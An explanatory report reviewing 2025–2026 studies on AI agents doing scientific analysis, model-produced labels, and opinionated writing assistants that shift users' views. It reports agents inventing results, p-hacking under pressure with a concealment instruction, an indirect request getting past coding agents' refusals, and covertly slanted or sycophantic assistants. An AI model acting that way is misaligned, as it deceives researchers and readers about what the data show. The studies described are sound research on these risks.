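In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (April 2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues examined what agents do when their own experiments, rather than other people's studies, contradict them. They built agents on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b and ran them more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. In one task, the agent had to identify the ions in an unknown solution by choosing which tests to run on a limited sample.

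Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that, for 619 of the tasks, the team labelled every step the agent took, such as proposing a hypothesis, running a test or revising a belief. In 68% of these records, the agent at least once got a result and carried on without using it. In 53% it made a claim it never tested, and in only 26% it revised a belief because a result contradicted it. In 7% it ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

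Some of this is less damning than it sounds. Many of the tasks involved carrying out a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation, where there may be little to revise. The rate of ignored evidence was highest on these tasks, at 82%. It fell to 60%, still a majority, on tasks that required the agent to work out something hidden, such as the ions in a solution. Also, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the runs, including its own, and an agent might use a result without mentioning it.

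Better instructions and tools made little difference. The choice of model explained far more of the variation in success than the choice of scaffold, the software that prompts the model and runs its tools. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, showing the agent part of a successful earlier attempt helped only if the extract went nearly all the way to the solution. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. But Xiao and Yu found a related weakness in their November test. Eight of nine models were less likely to change strategy when given a record of ten fruitless search steps than when given an equally long record of neutral searches.

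*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reported something similar in July. An agent that planned its own work moved from hypotheses to tests to results and then to new hypotheses, without ever stating a belief and updating it. A second agent, which had to record a probability for each hypothesis and tie every change to a particular piece of evidence, completed the whole cycle, including the belief update. It chose the probabilities itself, so they could be wrong, but a researcher could see which result had changed each one.

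## How far do a model's analysis choices decide the result?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, AI agents given the same data and question often reached different, sometimes opposite, conclusions using methods that reviewers accepted. The conclusions depended on which model did the analysis and what it was instructed to expect or look for. Agents also make it easy for a researcher to run hundreds of analyses, either to find a convenient result or to test how fragile a result is.

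### Defensible choices and chance findings

Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices that can change the result of an analysis. Someone studying social media and teenagers' mood has to decide how to measure use, which teenagers to leave out, which other factors to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. If each of these four choices has three options, there are 81 possible analyses.

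Before AI agents could do the work, many-analyst studies, in which many analysts answer one question from the same data, showed how much analysis choices matter. In a well-known 2018 study, 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, according to *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026). In a 2022 study, 73 teams working on a question about immigration and social policy disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Gao and Xiao (2026) estimate in *When AI Analysts Disagree* that a third study, with 164 finance teams, took about 27 person-years of work, which helps explain why such studies are rare.

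Having many possible analyses also makes false positives more likely. By convention, a result is significant if one at least as strong would occur no more than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. A single test of a true null therefore has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. For 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one "significant" result is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. Tests on one dataset are not independent, because they reuse the same people and similar measures. False positives then tend to occur together, which lowers the chance of getting at least one. For normally distributed test statistics, it is about 42% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and about 15% if the correlation is 0.9. Both are still well above the 5% that a reader who sees only one test would assume.

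### Nearly 5,000 analyses of three questions

In February 2026, Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents three datasets, each with a hypothesis and a precise definition of the quantity to estimate. One was the soccer data. Another came from a randomised trial of AI coding tools, and the agents tested whether the tools made programmers slower. The last came from a long-running American election survey, and the agents tested whether people who watch more TV news hold policy positions that fit their ideology more closely.

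The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B or Qwen3 Coder 480B. Each one cleaned the data, chose the variables and the statistical model, and reported whether the data supported the hypothesis. Bertran and colleagues used five versions of the instructions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one assumed it was true. The fourth told the agent to search exhaustively for defensible analyses that supported the hypothesis. The fifth made this the overriding goal and told the agent not to mention it in the report.

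A separate agent, also running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, audited the full record of each run. It checked whether the reported numbers matched the computed ones and whether the methods suited the data. In pilot runs, some agents had reported invented results, and others had recalled the published soccer findings instead of analysing the data. Of the 4,946 runs in the main experiment, 3,303 (67%) passed. The table shows the percentage that failed.

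| Model | Hypothesis probably false | Neutral | Hypothesis true | Find support | Find support above all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% | 5% | 3% | 41% | 48% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 19% | 17% | 33% | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 29% | 21% | 39% | 32% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31% | 29% | 31% | 82% | 84% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's low failure rates under the first three instructions may partly reflect leniency, since the same model was the auditor.

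Results still varied among the runs that passed the audit. For the TV news question, estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as how many variables the agent adjusted for and how it combined survey years. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was also higher under the most insistent instructions than under the sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points in the election survey and 66 in the programming trial. Removing the failed runs narrowed these gaps but did not close them. Bertran and colleagues do not say whether the two figures include failed runs, so the figures don't show how much the audit narrowed either gap.

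A mild expectation had much less effect than an instruction to find support. Agents told that the hypothesis was probably false differed only modestly from agents told that it was true. But the instructions to find support were extreme. They included using one-sided tests, holding back no data for checking the result and reporting only the most supportive analysis. Few researchers would write such instructions, so an ordinary request for supporting evidence would probably have a smaller effect.

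*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes a similar experiment in which Asher and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, reanalyse data from four political science studies that had found little or no effect. The agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and they refused plain requests for significant results, which they treated as misconduct. A less direct request got past the refusals, and it inflated the estimates more when the study's design left more choices open.

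### How a belief gets into an analysis

An experiment from July 2026 suggests that a belief alone can have a large effect if the agent does enough searching. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave Claude Code agents running on Sonnet 4.6 four disputed questions:

- Does immigration make people more or less willing to support the welfare state?
- Is drinking coffee good or bad for you?
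- Does using social media change teenagers' mental health?
- Does the balance between two groups of gut bacteria influence body mass index?

Each agent received a short paragraph assigning it a belief from one side of the debate. All the agents had the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none was asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, using earlier results to decide what to try next, and then chose one of the 100 as its final report. With 20 agents for each belief, there were 160 reports. GPT-5.4 reviewed them and found no major methodological error in 137, and human reviewers also passed most of a sample.

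On immigration, the estimates of agents with opposing beliefs differed by an average of 0.020, or 2 percentage points of welfare support for every percentage-point rise in the immigrant share. The estimates of human teams with opposing views on immigration had differed by 0.028 on the same data, so the gap between agents was about 72% as large. Agents with opposing beliefs also reported different results on the other three questions.

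The logs show that the bias entered in two stages. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got almost the same results. The gap between their results then grew as they used what they had found to choose different analyses. It widened again at the end, because agents tended to report an analysis whose result was closer to their assigned belief than the average result of their last round.

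In one example, two agents got nearly the same small negative estimate from a simple regression. The agent with the anti-immigration belief treated this as evidence that immigration reduces welfare support. The agent with the pro-immigration belief identified differences between countries as a likely explanation and adjusted for them. Adjusting for such differences is good practice, but an agent that does so only when a result contradicts its belief will still produce biased findings.

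The agents also favoured different measures. Analyses based on the number of immigrants already in a country tended to give negative results, and those based on new arrivals tended to give positive ones. Agents with the pro-immigration belief had about twice the odds of using new arrivals. A reader of one final report would see a reasonable measure but not the other analyses the agent had tried.

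Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration data to remove any real relationship with welfare attitudes. The two groups of agents still differed by 0.008, which must have come from their analysis choices. This is the multiple-testing problem again, with 100 analyses to choose from instead of 20.

Belief may have mattered more here than in Bertran and colleagues' experiment because these agents had to try 100 analyses and pick one. The gap was close to zero in the first round, which fits this explanation. Bertran and colleagues' decision to fix the quantity to estimate probably isn't the reason, because Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they fixed it too. But neither team varied the amount of searching while keeping everything else the same.

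The evidence on human analysts is mixed too. Bertran and colleagues cite studies in which analysts' prior beliefs about the hypothesis were only weakly related to their results, whereas Miao and colleagues describe a gap in results between human teams with different views on immigration. Those views are distinct from beliefs about the hypothesis, since someone can favour immigration and still expect it to weaken support for the welfare state.

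The framing of a request can also distort a model's report of a finished analysis. In September 2026, Balani and Panda gave a language model fixed summaries of results and varied only the request. When they asked for brutal criticism of a real and consistent effect, 29 of 30 responses wrongly cast doubt on it, compared with none under a neutral request. When they asked for any sign of a positive finding in a study too small to settle the question, all 30 responses got the conclusion wrong, but most overstated the case for no effect, the opposite of what the user hoped for.

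The model did not change its conclusion in any of 120 responses about an apparent effect that a confounding variable explained. Another language model judged all the responses, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, asking for harsh criticism to avoid flattery may distort the response in a different way, and a neutral request is a better starting point for researchers.

### Different models prefer different methods

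In November 2026, Gao and Xiao reported an experiment with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. The agents tested six hypotheses about trading in a large American stock fund from 2015 to 2024. A few choices explained much of their disagreement. On trading volume, for example, the choice between counting dollars and counting shares explained 95% of the variation. Agents that counted dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be right, because a higher price can raise the dollar value of trading even if fewer shares change hands. The agents disagreed about what "volume" means, which a researcher could settle before running any analysis.

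Agents running on the same model also often chose the same method. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation (how strongly one price change predicts the next), while every Opus agent used a variance ratio, which compares price variation over shorter and longer periods. To measure trading volume, only 60 of the 150 Claude agents counted shares, but 34 of the 35 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex did. The middle half of the volume estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points for the Claude agents and 1.7 for the OpenAI ones. A researcher who repeated the analysis only with OpenAI's models might have concluded that the result was robust, when nearly all the agents had used the same measure.

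After agents received written reviews from other agents, 42% changed their measure, but the overall spread of estimates barely changed. Gao and Xiao then showed the agents the five highest-rated reports. In the groups that converged, the spread of estimates based on the same measure fell by 80% to 99%, but this seems to have been mostly imitation. On volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement between agents is therefore weak evidence if they have seen each other's answers.

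### When a model labels the texts

A model can also change a result before the statistical analysis begins, when it turns text into data. Researchers use models to label things like the topic of a news story or the quality of an essay, then analyse the labels. They often pick a model by its benchmark score, but two models with the same score can make different mistakes.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new antibiotic causes more rashes than an old one, and they use a model to identify rashes from the notes of 1,000 patients on each drug. In each group, 100 patients had a rash. Model A misses 40 of the rashes in the new-drug group, and model B misses 40 in the old-drug group. Both models label 98% of the notes correctly. But model A's labels show 60 rashes on the new drug and 100 on the old one, so the new drug seems to cause 40% fewer. Model B's labels show 100 on the new drug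 and 60 on the old one, so the new drug seems to cause two-thirds more.

This example adapts one in *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026). In Yang and Wang's own simulation, the true effect of the drug was 1.0. The least accurate labeller, which was 85% accurate and made random mistakes, came closest with an estimate of 0.62. Two labellers that were about 94% accurate, but whose mistakes depended on which drug the patient took, gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

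Real models differ in this way too. Pairs of leading models gave different answers on 16% to 38% of the 12,032 questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Yang and Wang also had eight models relabel the data from two published studies. One was a trial of a literacy programme, in which human graders' essay scores had given an effect of 0.44. The models' scores gave effects from 0.19 (Olmo-3-7B) to 0.35 (Gemma-3-27B). Averaging the models would not have recovered the original estimate, because all eight were below it. GPT-oss-120B's scores had the highest correlation with the human graders' scores, but Gemma's gave an estimate closer to the original, so agreement with the graders was not a reliable guide either.

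The other study found that Russian state television was more likely to mention the country's officials in good economic news than in bad. The result reversed when the labels came from Gemma-3-27B or Qwen-2.5-72B. The choice of model can therefore decide the finding, just as the choice of statistical method can. The reanalysis doesn't establish which result is right, because the original labels came from crowd workers and may also contain mistakes.

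In the largest test of this problem, *Large Language Model Hacking* (September 2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science. They then used both the models' labels and human labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as two parties' manifestos. The table shows how often the models' labels led to a different conclusion from the human ones. The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed an effect and those where they did not.

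| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Wrong direction | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26.9% | 32.4% | 4.2% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The largest Llama model missed far fewer effects than the smallest but produced just as many false positives. Random labels produced far fewer false positives, because their errors had nothing to do with which group a text belonged to. In many cases the models' errors were evidently correlated with the group, which is the problem Yang and Wang describe.

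Conclusions changed most often when the result from the human labels was close to the 5% threshold, where a few different labels can change the conclusion. A second team of human labellers would presumably change some of those conclusions too. But Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, so the remaining texts were probably easier than usual. The models were from the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

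A researcher could easily manipulate the result by choosing among models and prompts. Each task had at least 90 combinations of the two, and for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect, at least one combination gave a significant result. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) similarly counts the model, the prompt and the sampling settings as researcher degrees of freedom. Researchers can limit these by committing to their choices in advance.

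A small set of human labels can be more useful than a huge set from a model. Baumann and colleagues found a false-positive rate of about 10% with 100 human labels and no model labels, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed the two without a statistical correction. But a sample that small can easily miss a real effect. Corrections that use human labels to adjust for the model's errors also reduced false positives, but they increased the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

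### Using cheap analysis to test a result

The same low cost lets researchers find out how much a result depends on one choice. A multiverse analysis runs many defensible versions of an analysis and reports all the results. Gao and Xiao built a system that does this for published papers. One agent lists the possible choices, another rejects the invalid ones and sets the standard for significance before seeing any results, and others run and check the analyses. They applied it to ten papers from a management journal, at a median of $56 and about three hours of agent time per paper.

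The system reproduced the original estimates of all ten papers. In nine of them, at least one main result kept its direction in most of the alternative analyses. Statistical significance was much less stable. Only two papers had a main result that stayed significant in the published direction in more than half of the analyses, and two others had no main result that was significant in that direction in any of them. No main result was significant in the published direction in more than 78% of the analyses, so when Gao and Xiao describe support for the published conclusions as ranging "from unanimous to zero", "unanimous" can refer only to direction.

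A paper can be right even if its conclusion holds in a low share of the analyses. The agents often chose stricter methods for calculating uncertainty than the original researchers had, and these can make a real effect non-significant. The share also gives every analysis equal weight, even if some are nearly duplicates. The most useful finding may be which choice affects the result most. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative, so a reader would know to ask which definition is better.

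Such a check can also support a published result. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study and let them make the choices its report didn't specify. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented choices made little difference.

Miao and colleagues propose a number for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses someone could have run. They call it the m-value:

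m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at least as low, share with a result at least as high)

An m-value describes how a result varies when the same data are analyzed in other ways, whereas a p-value describes how it might vary with new data and the same analysis. If 1% of the analyses give a result as low as the reported one, m is 0.02. For immigration and welfare, Miao and colleagues used 4,392 analyses by agents with positive, negative or neutral beliefs, which cost about $100. If the human teams' results were typical of these analyses, about 5% would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant human results.

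Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of selective reporting, which is plausible, but the human results may also look unusual because agents try a narrower range of methods. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that no agent used. Gao and Xiao found a similar gap in finance. None of their 150 agents used an approach that 58% of the human teams had chosen, though the instructions may have steered the agents away from it. The best analysis can also have a low m-value. If most agents fail to adjust for differences between countries, the few that do adjust may get the most unusual results.

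## Can a model change a researcher's conclusion unnoticed?

A model can probably change a researcher's conclusion unnoticed, but no published experiment seems to have tested this directly with researchers weighing studies in their own field. In experiments with members of the public, assistants built to favour one side changed what people wrote and what they later said they believed, and most people didn't notice. Warning them didn't help. A typical disclosure statement includes too little detail for readers to judge whether a model influenced a paper's conclusion.

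### Four routes of influence

A model can change a researcher's conclusion without stating anything false, through the studies it shows first, the framing it offers, the sentences it suggests and the objections it leaves out.

When a researcher asks a model about social media and teenagers' mental health, the model might open its answer with three studies that found harm and put everything else under the heading "risks". If the researcher starts a sentence with "The evidence suggests", the model might finish it with "a consistent link with depression". If the model never mentions that most of the studies measured everything at one point in time, the researcher may not think of it either.

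A model's selection of studies can mislead even a researcher who reasons perfectly about the ones they see. Suppose there are ten independent studies, of which six each double the odds that social media causes harm and four each halve them. Together they multiply the odds by 2⁶⁻⁴, or 4, so a researcher who began at even odds should end up 80% sure that it causes harm. If the model shows five of the six studies that point to harm and only one of the four that point against it, the researcher will multiply the odds by 2⁵⁻¹, or 16, and end up 94% sure. They couldn't detect the mistake from the studies they were shown.

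Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested the effects of framing and position on 2,004 people. Participants saw mock search results on debated health topics. Some pages had an AI-generated summary at the top or in the middle that stressed either benefits or harms, and the control pages had none. The table shows how far each kind of summary moved people compared with the control group, in standard deviations. Positive numbers are shifts towards the view that stresses benefits.

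| Outcome | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

People who saw opposite summaries therefore differed in their attitudes by about half a standard deviation. The summary's position on the page mattered less. Moving a summary about harms from the middle of the page to the top shifted attitudes by a further 0.17 standard deviations, but moving a summary about benefits had no detectable effect. Position also had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support.

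The results are only weak evidence that knowledge protects people. Participants who knew less about an issue were more easily swayed by summaries about benefits, but familiarity had no detectable effect on how much summaries about harms changed attitudes. "Familiarity" here also means an ordinary person's knowledge of a topic in the news, which is far less than a specialist's.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

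In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had secretly prompted it to argue for one side.

People who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. These shifts in opinion were small, around 0.2 standard deviations.

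Laziness explains only part of the assistant's influence. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without its help and took only 11.5% entirely from its suggestions. It most influenced the writing of those who finished quickly, but people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences still leaned towards its side.

Only 10% of participants thought the slanted assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it supported their opinion, compared with 30% when it opposed their opinion. Even when it opposed their opinion, more than half called it balanced and reasonable. A researcher is therefore less likely to notice that a model is one-sided when it supports their opinion.

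One weakness of the experiment is that Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for participants' opinions beforehand, in case stating an opinion made them stick to it. Instead, they asked afterwards what participants had believed before the task. Those recollections also differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant people had used. A researcher who checks for influence by trying to remember what they used to think may be relying on a memory that the model has already changed.

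Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, fixed this weakness in two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 and described in Dolan (2026), *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, some of them with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. On a five-point scale, the opinions of people who received these suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the suggested position than those of people who wrote alone.

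A third group read a list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote without its help. Their opinions shifted less, so the suggestions seem to have an effect beyond that of the arguments alone. If this applies to research, asking a model for a list of arguments may be safer than letting it complete your sentences.

About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. People chose whether to accept suggestions, so this comparison is not randomised. But those who refused were presumably already more sceptical of testing, which would make the shift look smaller than it was.

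The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the suggestions came from GPT-4. The opinions of people who had the assistant moved towards its side, while the control group's did not move. Roughly three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

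The team also warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The experiments measured opinions only shortly after the task, so the effect may fade over time or build up with repeated use.

A warning label also failed in a different setting. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about real personal conflicts. A label saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less, but did not reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make up with the other person. People who trust a model less may therefore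 think they are safer from its influence than they are.

### From recalling ideas to judging them

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people to find out how suggestions that someone rejects can still influence them. The participants had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant based on GPT-3. The interviewers replayed each session on screen and asked what the person had been thinking at each point.

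Writing usually starts with searching your memory for something to say. In these sessions, a suggestion appeared after a writer had stopped typing for about two seconds, when they were likely to be thinking. The writers stopped to read it and asked themselves whether they agreed. One said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." If they broadly agreed, or saw nothing wrong with the sentence, they often kept it. They then reworded it and added examples from their own lives, which made the idea feel like theirs.

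In what Bhat and colleagues call reactive writing, the writer asks "Do I agree with this suggestion?" instead of "What do I think about this?", and can answer yes to many different suggestions. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news and harassment, because the critical suggestions "weren't wrong".

A language model can easily change the emphasis of a researcher's summary of a contested literature. A researcher who had meant to begin with the studies' weaknesses might accept the model's opening sentence about their consistent findings, because the findings are in fact consistent. Each sentence would pass a fact check, but the summary would no longer emphasize the weaknesses as the researcher had intended.

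Rejecting a suggestion didn't always remove its influence. Some participants argued against suggestions they disagreed with, so the assistant still determined their topic. Most felt in full control because they could delete anything, although they could choose only among the ideas the assistant showed them. Some also checked suggestions less as they went on. One person read the first few in full, then began accepting later ones before finishing them.

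Bhat and colleagues also analysed the logs of 1,291 writing sessions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, was associated with about four times the odds of that topic appearing in the essay. In the text people wrote themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. People with an assistant also covered a narrower range of topics. They took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, because reading suggestions takes time.

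These logs come from the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, so they are not independent evidence that assistants influence writing. The figures for individual topics may exaggerate the effect, since an assistant that continues a person's text will suggest more about loneliness if the person has already started writing about it. The difference between the groups is more convincing because participants were randomly assigned an assistant. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, while those with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected.

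The setting was also extreme, because the assistant was deliberately biased and interrupted constantly. Most researchers probably use a chatbot in a separate window and have no reason to think it was told to take a side. But a chatbot can be one-sided without a hidden instruction. In the DeepTRACE audit, ordinary search systems gave one-sided answers to most of the debate questions.

### Text that sounds surer than its writer

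A model can also change the opinion that readers take from a paper without changing the researcher's own opinion. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested this with political opinions. In their main study, in June and July 2025, 1,501 British adults each responded to three proposals by rating their agreement, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the first paragraph, and the participants edited it until it reflected their opinion.

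About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without being told who or what had written them. The next table shows how much higher they rated the AI-assisted text on four qualities and how acceptable the writers said they would find each change, both on 100-point scales.

| How the text or writer seemed | Change with AI | Writers' acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
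| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Readers also rated the writers as 7.8 points more confident. This may do little harm in a political paragraph, but in a review of disputed studies the degree of confidence is a large part of the message. Dropping "may" from "nudges may work under some conditions" changes the conclusion, even though it makes the sentence sound better.

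The effect shrank but did not disappear when the model had the writer's full paragraph. Across the 20 qualities that readers rated on such a scale, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's agreement rating, 6.0 when it had to "improve" the paragraph and 4.8 when it had to "rewrite" it. Researchers often treat polishing as harmless. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, for example, argues that it doesn't reduce authors' understanding if they have already documented their argument. That may be true, but readers could still get a stronger claim than the authors intended.

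The writers could have corrected the AI paragraphs, but they changed only 23% of them, mostly in minor ways. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those cases they gave as a reason that it reflected their opinion better.

Röttger and colleagues then tested whether writers accepted the distortions because they didn't know about them. In a second study, with 669 new writers, some saw a notice saying, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. These writers edited the AI text no more often than the others and liked it just as much. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation and that people accept some distortion in return for clearer, more confident writing.

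However, the notice described only a general tendency, so a writer could believe it and still not see that the paragraph on the screen overstated their opinion. In a questionnaire, the writers also objected to exaggeration, but not to specific sentences that they then kept. So both explanations may be partly true.

A third study suggests why the trade-off is hard to avoid. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Generating several versions and using trained software to pick the one closest to the writer's own position cut it by about 55%. But this also made the text seem less clear and less confident, and writers preferred it to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Readers tend to see a writer as clearer and more confident when the opinion seems more extreme, so reducing the exaggeration weakens those impressions too.

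Exaggeration also affected readers. In June 2026, nearly 8,000 people rated their agreement with political proposals before and after reading paragraphs from the main study. The AI paragraph moved readers' ratings 2.9 points further than the human one, on a 100-point scale, when AI had greatly changed readers' impression of the writer, but there was no detectable difference when it had changed that impression little.

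### Do these results apply to researchers?

The participants in all these experiments were members of the public, and most spent a few minutes on a short opinion piece. They had little at stake and no literature to consult. Researchers who have worked on a question for ten years could be harder to influence, because they have read many of the studies, expect colleagues to object and may spend months on a paper. But they also use models for much longer, and often for the parts of a literature they know least.

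Requarth argues in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (*The Transmitter*, May 2026) that experts should not count on being exceptions. An expert can recognise a bad suggestion, he says, but that is a different skill from noticing that the suggestions have changed which problems seem important. A neuroscientist could reject every comment a model makes on her grant proposal and still come away thinking about different questions.

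Some evidence comes from other professions. A roll of loaded dice influenced the sentences that German legal professionals gave. Estate agents' valuations followed a manipulated asking price as closely as students' did, but the agents mostly denied that the price had affected them. In another study, people answered law school admission questions with ChatGPT's help. Those who knew more about AI were more confident about their performance but worse at judging how well they had done.

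These studies make it hard to trust an expert's own sense of being unaffected. They are weaker evidence about research conclusions, because an irrelevant number influencing a single estimate is much simpler than a model influencing a judgement about fifty papers. Requarth accepts that scientists may be more resistant than other people. He also says nobody has run the study he most wants to see, which would follow scientists who use AI in their own field and look for changes in their thinking they haven't noticed.

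The largest experiment on researchers measured how often they revised their papers, not whether their conclusions changed unnoticed. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) sent AI-generated feedback on 15,542 preprints to their authors in June and August 2024, and compared these preprints with 15,478 others whose authors got none. Within a month, the group that got feedback had posted 12.55% more revisions. Revisions were rare in both groups, so the increase was only 0.005 revisions per paper, or about 78 in total.

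The experiment shows that unrequested AI feedback can lead some researchers to change a paper, but it does not show that the feedback changed their conclusions. Wang and colleagues classified the edits and found that the feedback group leaned towards changing substance rather than wording, but they call this analysis exploratory. They found significant effects only among less established authors, those citing fewer references and those outside English-speaking countries. Many authors may never have opened the feedback, so its effect on those who read it could be larger.

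A case study from late 2025 is closer to the kind of collaboration this report covers. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026) had 13 climate scientists assess the evidence on whether AMOC, a major system of Atlantic currents, is stable. Observations, climate models and records of the distant past provide conflicting evidence on this. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted an outline, which the scientists revised. Gemini 3 Pro Preview then drafted the sections and chose the initial sources for them from a collection of about 1,660 papers.

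All four routes of influence were open in this project, because the model proposed the structure, the first sources and the first sentences, and reviewed the scientists' revisions. The scientists still contributed 58.3% of the final report, and they increased the number of references from 26 in the model's drafts to 79 in their edited sections. On the central dispute, whether the currents could reach a tipping point, the model's draft cited three papers and the scientists' version cited 13.

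The scientists also kept most of what the model had written. Buck and colleagues count this as a sign of the model's value, and it may be. But no comparable group wrote the same assessment without the model, so nobody can tell whether the scientists would have organised the dispute differently or reached another conclusion. The scientists were also co-authors of the paper, with the Google DeepMind researchers who tested the system with them. They noticed that the model had trouble identifying caveats and sometimes gave way when users pushed it.

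A fairly simple experiment could properly test this. Researchers would write down their conclusion on a disputed question in their field and then review the same set of papers. One group would use a neutral model, another a secretly slanted one, and a third no model. The experimenters could then compare the groups' conclusions, their confidence and the studies they relied on. Recruiting enough specialists would be the hard part, because a simple comparison needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size that Jakesch and colleagues found.

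### What authors have to disclose

If researchers can't reliably notice a model's influence on themselves, their readers need enough information to look for it. The main publishing rules deal mostly with responsibility. Since 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has said that chatbots can't be authors because they can't be responsible for the work. It asks authors to describe how they used AI in the cover letter and the paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals in all fields, takes a similar position.

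These rules identify who is responsible for a conclusion, but that person may not know how much a model influenced it. The participant who told Bhat and colleagues that the assistant had not influenced him, because he had rejected some of its suggestions, would presumably have written the same thing in a disclosure statement. Researchers asked on a form whether AI affected their conclusions would mostly give sincere answers of this kind. It would be more useful to ask them what they did, because they can answer that from records.

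Authors may also have reasons to disclose less about their use of AI than they could. In another study by Röttger and colleagues, readers trusted AI-assisted writers with slightly more money in a game, but they had not been told about the assistance. Disclosure might remove that advantage. Researchers whose first language isn't English tend to use writing help more, so they have more to disclose, for a reason unrelated to the quality of their science.

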